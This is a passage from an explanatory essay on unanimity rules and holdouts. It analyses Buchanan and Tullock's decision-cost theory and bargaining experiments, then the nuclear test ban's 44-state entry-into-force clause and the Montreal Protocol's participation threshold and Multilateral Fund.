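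In 1782, Rhode Island's refusal alone blocked the import duty for every state and left its own position unchanged. Under Article VII, its refusal could defeat the Constitution only if at least four other states also refused. Its fallback payoff was also worse, since a state that stayed out would be alone beside a union that could tax or exclude its goods. The new federal government began work in 1789 without Rhode Island, which joined in 1790 under the threat of measures against its trade.

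Article VII probably weakened New York and Virginia less than it weakened Rhode Island. New York and Virginia were each so large that a union without either one would have been worth much less to the other states, however many ratifications the text required. Rhode Island was small, and most of its power in 1782 had come from the voting rule.

### The two costs of a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock give a general account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a group before knowing what it will vote on. Their answer, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, depends on two costs.

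*External costs* are the losses that a member expects from other people's decisions. Suppose any resident of a town can order repairs to a street and charge them to all the taxpayers. Each resident pays only a small part of the bill for their own street, so the town repairs far too many streets and everyone pays for work that mostly helps somebody else. Fewer orders go through if two residents must agree, and fewer still if ten must. Under unanimity the expected external cost is zero, because any member can veto a decision that would leave them worse off.

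*Decision-making costs* are the time and effort that members spend reaching agreement. As the number of members who must agree grows, these costs rise slowly at first and then steeply near unanimity. As in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the others can replace a member who asks for too much, unless the rule requires almost everyone to agree. Buchanan and Tullock expect the rewards to go to the most stubborn members under unanimity. They think decision-making costs might approach infinity in a large group if they include the loss of good agreements that the group never reaches.

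The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The following figures are invented for one member of a group of thirteen.

| States that must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| 7 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| 9 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 11 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 13 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Nine states is the best rule in the table for this member. Suppose the member would lose 30 if the states did not act together. It would then support common action if the rule required seven, nine or eleven states, but not if it required five or thirteen. At five, it would expect to lose too much from what the others might do to it. At thirteen, it would expect to lose more from the bargaining than from the problem. So a voting rule can determine whether a group should act at all, as well as how it decides.

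A simple majority has no special status in this theory, and a group may sensibly use different rules for different matters. For decisions that could take away someone's property, the external cost may stay high unless almost everyone has to agree. The Articles had two rules, but they put the import duty under the same requirement as changes to the whole system of government.

The curve steepens more because no party's consent can replace another's than because many people must agree. Seven states that must all consent will find it harder to reach agreement than thirteen states of which any seven are enough. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to a zoning rule. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because there may not be enough other objectors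 to block the exception.

Buchanan and Tullock also argue that everyone could agree in advance to give up unanimity, provided nobody knows which side they will be on in later votes. The American states do not fit this assumption well, because New York knew it had a valuable port and Virginia knew how much land it claimed. The theory explains well why the unanimity rule made agreement difficult in the 1780s, but it does not show that Rhode Island should have agreed to abandon the rule.

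### Wicksell's taxes and the reason to hide preferences

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for near-unanimity in 1896. According to Buchanan and Tullock, he thought that many public projects that could not win even a majority under the usual taxes might pass quickly under a rule of "relative unanimity", which requires almost everyone's consent. A stricter rule can have this result if the group can change who pays.

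Suppose a harbour costs 90 and is worth 70 to one state and 20 to each of two others. With equal taxes of 30, the first state gains 40 and the other two lose 10 each, so the harbour fails by two votes to one. If the first state pays 56 and the others pay 17 each, they gain 14, 3 and 3, so all three can vote for it. When a project is worth more than it costs, there is always a way to divide the bill so that everyone benefits. Requiring broad consent pushes the group to look for that division.

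But the states have to know what the harbour is worth to each of them, and each has a reason to understate it. Buchanan and Tullock trace this to the *bargaining range*, the set of deals that would leave every party better off. The total gain is 20 however the states share it, so if one state pays less in taxes, the others must pay more. Suppose the first state claims the harbour is worth only 55 to it, and the others claim 15 each. The claims add up to 85, which is less than the cost, so the states may abandon a harbour that is really worth 110.

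Buchanan and Tullock think that rational parties would recover from such a failure, because the gain would still be available and the failed talks would have taught each party something about the others. On this view, hiding preferences wastes time and effort but does not prevent a good agreement in the end. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that unanimous agreement would normally be almost impossible. Mailath and Postlewaite's result in section two supports the more pessimistic view for large groups, where a voluntary deal can fail however long the parties talk.

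The problem also gets worse as the group grows, even when every member has the same veto. When two parties negotiate, each knows that its concession may be enough to close the deal. With three, a party that concedes may still get nothing because another one refuses, so it is less willing to concede. Parties that know little about one another also tend to be more stubborn. One remedy is to divide a large agreement into a series of small exchanges. Less is at stake in each exchange, so a party gains less by holding out.

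### Experiments on voting rules

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested whether unanimity makes agreement harder to reach than majority rule does. They put Oxford students in groups of three with £20 to divide. Each student proposed a division, the group voted on all the proposals, and a random draw decided which one counted. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. In the standard theoretical solution, the first proposal always passes under either rule. In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity.

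Under majority rule, proposers learned to offer one player enough to win their vote and to ignore the third. In the last ten periods, 78% of proposals gave somebody nothing, and the proposer typically kept a little under 60% of the total. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%.

Unanimity also seemed to make individual players tougher. When an offer matched what a player could theoretically expect from another round, players rejected it 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is riskier under majority rule because the next proposal may leave the player out. In the 22 cases where a player under unanimity rejected the proposal that counted, these players were offered 28% on average, then 32% in the next round. If that is 32% of the smaller sum, it is worth about 29% of the original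 one, so they gained little by rejecting the earlier offer.

A second experiment, Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), casts doubt on the explanation. It used groups of three and seven, and halved the sum after each failure.

| First-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

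Larger groups failed more often under both rules, as Buchanan and Tullock expected. They also expected unanimity to increase failures more in larger groups, but the gap in failure rates between the rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and only 8 in groups of seven. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance. The effect of unanimity is less certain than that of group size because there were only eight sessions.

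This time, unanimity did not make individual players tougher overall. Among players in groups of seven who were offered less than an equal share, 75% accepted under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. Proposals still failed more often under unanimity because so many people had to accept. In the unanimity groups of seven, 91% of votes on other players' proposals were in favour. If those votes were independent, all six other players would accept 57% of the time. They actually did so 67% of the time. An agreement can therefore fail fairly often even when no one bargains especially hard.

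The measured losses were also modest compared with the steep rise in costs that the theory predicts. In the first experiment, failures in the first round destroyed an average of about 3% of the money under unanimity and just over 1% under majority rule. In the second, where each failure cost much more, groups of seven lost about 16.5% under unanimity and 12.5% under majority rule. Those differences would matter less to most people than the risk of being left with nothing.

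But these games leave out much of what real negotiators do. The players could not talk or make threats, and could show displeasure only by voting no. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* adds a discussion before each proposal, in which every second of talk makes the game more likely to end without a deal. The paper reports that groups talked longer under unanimity.

All the players in Miller and Vanberg's unanimity games also had the same veto and voted on the same proposals, which may explain why their shares were so equal. Miller and Vanberg describe an earlier experiment by John Kagel and others in which only one of three players had a veto. That player got a larger share, and groups took longer to agree than they did without a veto player. Maryland was in much the same position after the other twelve states had ratified.

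### What a veto can reveal

Members of a group may also disagree because they have different information, even though they all want the same outcome. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue that unanimity is a poor rule for such a group because a member with mild doubts cannot express them in the vote without stopping the proposal. Consensus has the same weakness in their model. They recommend a majority rule with a separate veto, under which a proposal passes if enough members vote for it and nobody uses the veto. A doubtful member can then vote no and still let the majority decide.

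The same economists tested these rules in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016). Groups of nine guessed whether a hidden jar was red or blue, and every member earned more if the group was right. Each member saw one ball from the jar, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the group could choose blue only if everyone agreed. Groups guessed wrong 38.3% of the time under unanimity, 12.7% under majority rule with a veto, and 12.3% under simple majority rule. Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity came from failing to choose blue when the jar was blue, which is similar to rejecting a good reform.

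Majority rule did much worse when one member could have decisive evidence. In this version, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red. One red ball is therefore 30 times as likely to come from the red jar. Eight blue balls are only about 16 times as likely to come from the blue jar, so one member who draws a red ball should overrule eight who draw blue ones. Groups were wrong 29.3% of the time under majority rule, 10.0% under unanimity and 13.3% under majority rule with a veto. The difference between unanimity and majority rule with a veto could be due to chance.

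The jar experiment did not allow discussion before the vote. Bouton and colleagues cite work by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, who found that discussion greatly reduces the effect of the voting rule, so the gap would probably be smaller among diplomats. A separate veto also does nothing about holdouts, because every member can still stop the agreement.

### When unanimity is worth the cost

The best argument for unanimity is that a majority can impose a project that makes the group as a whole worse off. Suppose three states split the 30 cost of a road equally. The road is worth 14 to each of two states and nothing to the third. Those two gain 4 each and outvote the third, which loses 10, so the group loses 2. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock compare this to factory smoke. A majority that makes others pay for its benefits harms them in much the same way, but people see the harm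 from smoke more readily.

One objection is that unanimity also lets a member block a project that would harm it only slightly and help everyone else a lot. Miller and Vanberg discuss Joel Guttman's version of this objection and reply that the winners could compensate the loser, as in the harbour example. This is right in principle, but compensation faces the same practical obstacles as Buchanan and Tullock's test for blockers.

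Unanimity can also stop a group from settling too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) studies negotiations in which the amount to be shared may grow if the parties wait. In theory, a majority may take a small deal now even when everyone would do better on average by waiting, while a group that needs unanimity never settles too early in this way. The paper's experiment supports both predictions. Delay under unanimity is therefore not always harmful, although it usually is when the gain shrinks over time, as in Miller and Vanberg's games.

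A veto is most valuable to a member that could suffer a large, permanent loss and expects to be in the minority repeatedly. It is less valuable if the losses are small and likely to even out over many votes, or if a member can leave easily. The time and effort of bargaining are easier to bear in a small group whose members know one another and can wait for agreement. Deeply divided groups have the hardest choice, because their members have the most to fear from majority decisions and the most difficulty reaching unanimous ones. Buchanan and Tullock advise such groups to decide fewer things together.

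By these standards, Maryland had a better case than Rhode Island. The ownership of the western lands would have been very hard to reopen after ratification, and Maryland was asking for a rule that treated all the states alike. The import duty would have taken some revenue from Rhode Island, but every state would have paid it, and Congress could not postpone its debts for long. Rhode Island's objection may still have been honest. A small state might reasonably have feared what Congress would do with a permanent income, and the threats to Rhode Island's trade in 1790 suggest that it had some reason to worry about the other states' power.

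## The nuclear test ban: a treaty that waits for 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. By August 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026). The treaty is still not in force because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified it. Any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing, whereas the American Constitution could take effect even if four of the thirteen states refused.

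### How the list came to have 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has ratified it. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reprints the two conditions for listing. A state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996 and take part in that year's session. It also had to appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

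The governments that wanted a list were mainly concerned about eight states. Five were the nuclear powers that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear capabilities and stayed outside that treaty. Johnson (2009) reports in *Unfinished Business* that when Britain suggested a formula covering only these eight in March 1996, Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the last three a recognized nuclear status, while India and Israel objected that it singled them out.

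The longer list made the target less obvious, but it also gave a veto to 36 other states. Bangladesh, one of the 36, told the Conference that its decision on ratifying would depend on "budgetary arithmetic". North Korea became a member of the Conference on 17 June, one day before the cut-off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred it from building nuclear weapons, so the negotiators did not count it among the states they most needed. It has since carried out six nuclear tests. The drafters kept Iraq off the list because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify.

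### Why Britain, Russia and China insisted

Most governments preferred an easier rule. Japan suggested requiring 30 ratifications and Australia 60. The United States wanted to require ratification by the five recognized nuclear powers plus a number of other states. Several proposals combined a list with a *waiver*, which would let the states that had ratified put the treaty into effect among themselves if the others took too long. Britain, Russia and China opposed any waiver and wanted the treaty to bind all eight nuclear-capable states from the start.

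They had different reasons for wanting the strict clause. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a certain number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the states that mattered would join. British officials also hoped that the clause would reassure Pakistan, since the treaty could not bind Pakistan without India, and that India would then hate to be alone outside the treaty. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia's motives are less clear, but Johnson suggests that it wanted to be sure China would join and may have believed that China would stay out unless India joined. Pakistan supported the clause because of its rivalry with India, and Egypt because it wanted to bind Israel.

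The Conference works by consensus, as do the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so Britain, Russia and China could each block a text with a weaker clause. They may have been partly bluffing. A former American official recalled a memo in which Moscow proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Conference could not finish by September. If this is true, Russia was prepared to accept a treaty without India. Johnson thinks that the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, might have risked a more flexible clause if he had known. In late June, after President Clinton had spoken to the British prime minister, Britain instructed Weston to be more flexible, but by then it was too late to affect the text.

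On 20 June, Ramaker had offered a compromise that gave the named states five years to ratify. After that, 75 ratifications could be enough to bring the treaty into force, and a state that had ratified but opposed this step could postpone its own membership. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected the compromise at once. On the same day, Mexico's delegate warned that a single state could delay the treaty "for reasons having nothing to do with the topic", according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996).

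### India's objection and the move to New York

India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a test ban would otherwise freeze countries' weapons at different levels and preserve the lead of the existing nuclear powers.

Ramaker's first draft, in May, named the 37 states that would host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory for monitoring the ban. The argument was that hosting a facility already showed some commitment to the treaty. India was on the list and responded by withdrawing all its facilities from the monitoring system. A list like this gives states a reason to cooperate less, because doing so can get them off the list. Ramaker then switched to the reactor list, which India could not leave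 so easily.

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, rejected any clause that put pressure on India to join. In July she said that countries insisting on naming India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". Ramaker said for the record that the clause left every state free to decide for itself. That was legally correct, but it did not address the worry about political pressure, since everyone else would still be waiting for India.

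In August, China won a change to a text that the United States had wanted to treat as final. The two countries agreed that an on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in the treaty's Executive Council. The other states could accept China's demand and badly wanted its signature. The change infuriated India, whose own proposals had made no progress.

India then vetoed the treaty in the Conference. On 22 August, with Iran's support, it also stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly a report on the negotiations, even though the report left out the treaty text. Moments before the session closed, the Belgian ambassador asked the Conference to issue the draft treaty as an official document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia took that document to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty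 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

After the move to New York, India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from entering into force because Article XIV required India's ratification. The General Assembly could in principle have changed that article, and India drafted an amendment to do so. But changing it risked losing the support of the governments that had insisted on it, and more than two-thirds of the UN's members had already sponsored the resolution to adopt the treaty as it stood.

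### Whether India was a holdout or a blocker

American officials thought that India would refuse any test ban. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said India opposed the treaty just to keep its nuclear option. Indian officials presented their opposition as conditional. In late August, one said that India was prepared "even today" to negotiate a treaty linked to a timetable for disarmament, according to the United Nations (1996).

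India set conditions that no one could meet, and Johnson argues that India knew this. Under the definition in section one, India was a blocker even if it was sincere, because it preferred no treaty to any on offer. Its sincerity does affect whether a better treaty would have brought it in.

One way to test whether a party mainly wants what it asks for is to see whether it will take part of it. India refused to work with thirteen non-aligned countries that tried to strengthen the disarmament language in the treaty's preamble, which suggests that this language was not what it mainly wanted. But the Western nuclear powers would not improve the preamble unless India first promised to sign, so India never had to accept or refuse a serious offer.

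India's nuclear tests in May 1998, under Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, are also evidence. Johnson cites reports that Vajpayee had authorized tests in May 1996, during a first term that lasted 12 days. However, a different government conducted the final negotiations that summer, and it may have had different preferences. Outlook India's *In Isolation Ward Again* also describes "an across-the-board domestic consensus" on staying out, which left that government little room to compromise.

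The most informative offer came on 8 August, when Ghose dropped the link between entry into force and disarmament and proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. India still would not have signed, but it apparently would have let the others go ahead. As a free rider, it could then have benefited from China's promise not to test while keeping its own option open. On this reading, India became a blocker because the clause named it. The offer is not conclusive evidence, because Ghose could expect Britain, Russia and China to refuse it, so India risked little by making it.

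### Nine states that can wait for one another

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine of the 44 states whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026) reports that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. This brought entry into force no closer, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

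Several of the nine have cited other states' conduct to explain their position. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign until its regional situation warranted it, and other governments took this to mean until India signed. India objected to the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm and said it would never sign "this unequal Treaty". Russia said in 2023 that it was mirroring the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents in the Senate debate had criticized the treaty's verification system.

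The Middle Eastern states disagreed during the negotiations. Egypt wanted the test ban to bind Israel and was also pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel wanted to be sure that the test ban served its security, and Iran objected to Israel's place in the test ban's Middle East group. These positions are thirty years old and may have changed. Neither China nor North Korea has set out a comparably clear condition for ratifying.

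Each state that has not ratified has less bargaining power because so many others have not ratified either. Suppose entry into force is worth 100 to the states that have ratified. If only India were left, its ratification would be worth 100 to them, and they would have good reason to offer it concessions or put pressure on it. Now suppose nine states are left, including India, and each of the other eight has an independent 50% chance of ratifying in the next decade. India's ratification would then complete the list only 0.4% of the time, so it would be worth about 0.4 to the states that have ratified. Even if each of the eight had a 90% chance, India's ratification would be worth only about 43.

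India could not ask for much in return for ratifying in this example, but it would not face much pressure either. A state that would rather keep the option to test can say that it is waiting for a rival, and nobody can show that it alone is stopping the treaty. In reality, the chances that each state ratifies are not independent, since one ratification could lead to others. If the United States ratified, Russia would lose its stated reason for staying out, but Pakistan could still wait for India.

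A state has less legal than political reason to wait for its rival to ratify, because under Article XIV the treaty's ban binds nobody until all 44 states have ratified. Some negotiators therefore hoped that Pakistan would ratify, knowing that the ban would not take effect without India. One explanation for Pakistan's refusal is that ratifying has immediate disadvantages. Under international law, a state that has ratified a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and a nuclear test would draw more criticism than it would have before ratification. The state would also have given up the chance to trade its ratification for something later.

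These early commitments are weak because states can take them back. Russia withdrew its ratification 23 years after giving it, which it could do because the treaty had never come into force. A developer who has bought Ann's plot in a final sale cannot undo the purchase. Even if eight of the nine missing states ratified, the ninth could not be sure that the others would stay.

### What works before the treaty is in force

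The signatories did not wait for the 44 before building the verification system. They set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff in Vienna run a network of monitoring stations and a data centre. The treaty's plan has 321 stations of four kinds:

| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves through the ground |
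| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations also gases |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |

There are also 16 laboratories for analysing radioactive samples. The plan kept four places open for stations that India had withdrawn, in the hope that India would join one day.

The system had its first important trial in October 2006, when North Korea set off a small nuclear device. Only 60% of the network was complete, but 20 stations detected the explosion, according to a comment in Johnson's book by Tibor Tóth, who then headed the Commission. Some picked up the shock waves and others the radioactive traces. The network also detected North Korea's five later tests, the last in 2017.

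On-site inspection is the most important part of the treaty's verification system that cannot operate yet. Sensors can locate an underground explosion, but if no radioactive gas escapes, it can be hard to prove that the explosion was nuclear. The treaty would let inspectors search the area for evidence if a state party requested an inspection and the Executive Council approved it. The Council will not exist until the treaty is in force, and until then no state has a duty to let inspectors in.

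In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. An inspection might have helped settle the dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. During the negotiations, Austria had proposed that the states that had ratified the treaty could apply it provisionally if entry into force took too long. The United States objected that provisional application could not legally force an inspection on a suspected state that refused to cooperate.

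Article XIV allows the states that have ratified to hold regular conferences on speeding up ratification. But they can decide only by consensus and cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify, and some delegates in 1996 dismissed the idea as a "handwringing conference". A draft declaration for the 2025 conference (CTBTO, 2025) expresses regret over the lack of tangible progress since 2023 by the nuclear-armed states whose ratification is still missing. It also notes that voluntary pauses in testing, unlike the treaty if it took effect, are neither permanent nor legally binding.

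Those pauses have held fairly well so far. The Korea Times reports that countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article by a campaigner against nuclear weapons, says the treaty functions because all the signatories comply with it. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, since a state that tests now breaks a norm that almost every other state has endorsed and can expect the network to detect the test. But the treaty was also partly a result of the decline in testing, since Russia, France and the United States had all suspended testing before the negotiations began, though France later resumed for a time.

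### Whether the clause was a mistake

Johnson thinks the clause was a mistake and compares it with earlier treaties that started with fewer parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only three named states and 40 others to take effect, which it did in 1970, less than two years after it was concluded. China and France did not join until 1992, but the treaty had 189 members by the end of 2008.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. The Clinton administration persuaded the Senate to approve it in April 1997 by arguing that the United States would otherwise miss out on important posts and decisions. A country can lose something by staying out of a treaty in force, but the named states that have not ratified the test ban lose very little by waiting, because under Article XIV it cannot take effect without them.

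Weston replied that a test ban without the main nuclear states would not achieve its purpose. The argument is serious because most of the other parties had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Comparing the rules proposed in 1996 with the ratifications in 2026 shows what the choice involved.

| Rule | Who proposed it | Would it be satisfied in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
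| 30 ratifications | Japan | Yes |
| 60 ratifications | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 65 ratifications | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 40 ratifications, including the five recognized nuclear powers | Sweden | No, three of the five are missing |
| 65 of the 68 states with nuclear technology | Iran | No, at least nine are missing |
| All eight nuclear-capable states | Britain, informally | No, six are missing |
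| All 44 states in Annex 2 | Final text | No, nine are missing |

The treaty would be in force under any of the rules that required only a simple number of ratifications, including India's. An early count in the Arms Control Association's *Signatories and Ratifiers* already shows 69 ratifications. Some of those states may have ratified readily because the treaty did not yet bind them, but 179 ratifications is so far above 65 that this probably would not have changed the result. Removing only India, Israel and Pakistan from the list of required states would not have brought the treaty into force, because ratifications from the United States, China and Russia are also missing.

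Bringing the treaty into force without the holdouts would also have achieved less than its supporters might expect. Inspectors could have visited parties such as Britain and France, but would have needed permission to enter China, Russia or North Korea. The case against requiring all 44 ratifications therefore depends on whether early entry into force would have persuaded more nuclear states to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that it might have persuaded the United States, although India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century.

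The clause also failed in its own purpose, because it could not make India join, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in June 1996 that requiring India's ratification would create "a hot-button political issue" in India. He favored keeping the clause flexible and persuading India over the following years.

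Some delegations suggested letting a state ratify on the condition that the treaty would not bind it until a particular rival had ratified too. This was meant to protect worried states without giving them a veto over everyone else. Pakistan, for example, could have named India, and the treaty would still have taken effect among the states that were ready. That would have met Pakistan's stated concern, and the states that ratified could have had an Executive Council and the right to inspect one another. It would not have satisfied Britain, which wanted to put pressure on India and had little to fear from an Indian test. No delegation turned the idea into a formal proposal.

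## The ozone treaty: a participation threshold and a fund for large holdouts

Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and solvents. The treaty took effect less than sixteen months later, on 1 January 1989, while the test ban has still not taken effect after thirty years. This is partly because of the treaties' different entry-into-force clauses.

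### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

Under *Article 16*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), at least eleven states had to ratify the treaty, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. A single state could have blocked the treaty only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption, and none did.

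The ozone clause answers Michael Weston's objection to a simple count of ratifications without naming any state. Eleven small consumers could not have brought the treaty into force, because their combined consumption would have been far below two-thirds of the total. A large consumer had no formal veto, since others could make up its share, but it could come close to having one. If the largest consumer had accounted for 30% of the total, the treaty could have entered into force without it only if states with nearly all the remaining consumption ratified.

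The clause fixed the shares at their 1986 level, so no state could increase its weight by consuming more while it decided whether to join. This also gave very little weight to poor countries whose consumption was about to grow.

### Why India and China still had bargaining power

The parties met in London in June 1990 to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), its head, Mostafa Tolba, told them that the 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, but that a hundred UN members were still outside the treaty. Two of those, evidently India and China, had over a third of the world's people. Unless such countries received incentives to avoid CFCs, he said, "there could be no meaningful Protocol".

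Countries with a small share of the market could still matter a great deal because their consumption could grow. Suppose the outsiders consume 10% of the world total and their consumption grows at an illustrative rate of 10% a year. Even if all the parties stopped at once, after about 24 years the outsiders would be consuming as much as the whole world did at the start. The OECD points out that emissions do the same damage wherever they occur. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

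India and China could therefore in practice block the long-term benefit, but not the benefit of the first few years. Their position was weaker than Carol's in the land example, where the developer lost money on a partial site, because the parties could start without India and China and had done so.

The two countries also had a reason to free ride, since other countries' cuts protected them too. But the costs of joining were real. In London, one developing country's delegate complained that the treaty would keep poor countries' production and consumption 70% below the level of rich ones. India's representative said that the original text discriminated against developing countries. India would have had reason to ask for money and technology whether its objections were sincere or strategic, so the request does not show which they were.

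### A fund that grew when more countries joined

A month before the London meeting, UNEP's *The proposed tripartite functions In the Funding Mechanisms for Montreal Protocol* (1990) estimated that capital spending would cost about $120 million over three years for the existing parties, and another $100–120 million if India, China, Brazil and others were included. The United States gave a lower estimate of $150–200 million for the entire budget.

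The parties settled on a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which they could raise by up to $80 million when more countries joined. The text does not name any country. Britain made a similar offer of its own of at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The contributors would therefore keep the extra money if India and China stayed out.

The fund pays what the treaty calls incremental costs, the extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory or buying a patent. This limits how much a holdout can get because, unlike Carol, a country that receives only its incremental costs gets none of the gain that its participation brings to others. Developing countries that had joined early, such as Mexico and Ghana, could apply under the same rules, so waiting did not get a country a better rate. The absence of India and China probably helped to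 create the fund, which also benefited the early joiners, much as Maryland's delay benefited New Jersey.

The contributors had reason to worry that other countries would learn to wait for payment. One major contributor accepted the fund only on the understanding that it would set no precedent for other negotiations.

The voting rule also protected both sides. Seven developing countries and seven others sit on the fund's Executive Committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority within each group. When all fourteen vote, no single member can block a decision, but any four members of one group can.

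At the end of the London meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend joining. This did not bind either government, but the extra money did not depend on the delegates' statements. The fund then grew as follows.

| Date | Event | Fund for 1991–93 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | London agreement | $160 million |
| June 1991 | China joins | $200 million |
| December 1992 | India has joined earlier in the year | $240 million |

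China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The parties approved the $40 million increase a week later, according to UNEP's *Decision III/22*. The last figure comes from a British minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament. The answer does not mention India, but the timing and size of the second increase suggest that India's accession prompted it.

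The parties also let the fund start without waiting for ratifications. The permanent fund was part of an amendment that needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, so the parties set up an interim fund by a decision of the London meeting. The interim fund started work in January 1991. By June 1991, only two parties had ratified the amendment.

Bargaining continued after countries joined. By June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million, although contributors had pledged $53 million for that year. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reports that India was complaining in 1995 that it had expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million. India later asked for $250 million to stop producing CFCs. The World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, and India got $82 million after four years of argument, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). When a fund covers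 only costs, recipients have a reason to exaggerate them and contributors have a reason to dispute the claims.

India may have had less leverage by then because it was already bound by the treaty, but it still had some. Hansard (1990) quotes Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, explaining that a developing country could go back to the other parties if too little money or technology threatened its ability to comply. Each new set of controls also gives countries another chance to bargain. In 2013 the fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced CFCs. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) notes that China also promised to retire unused factory capacity.

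### How a threshold makes each member pivotal

A participation threshold removes vetoes, and it can also give countries a new reason to join. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 3. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, but a country that leaves the cutting to the other nine gets 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without a treaty nobody cuts.

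Now suppose that a treaty requires its members to cut, but only once seven countries have ratified it. If six have ratified, the seventh gets 7 − 4 = 3 by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so it ratifies. Each of the seven members faces this choice, because the treaty would lapse if any of them left. An eighth country stays out. The treaty is already in force without it, so it gets 7 by refusing and would get only 8 − 4 = 4 by joining.

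| Threshold | Countries that join | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | none join, as three members would lose 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
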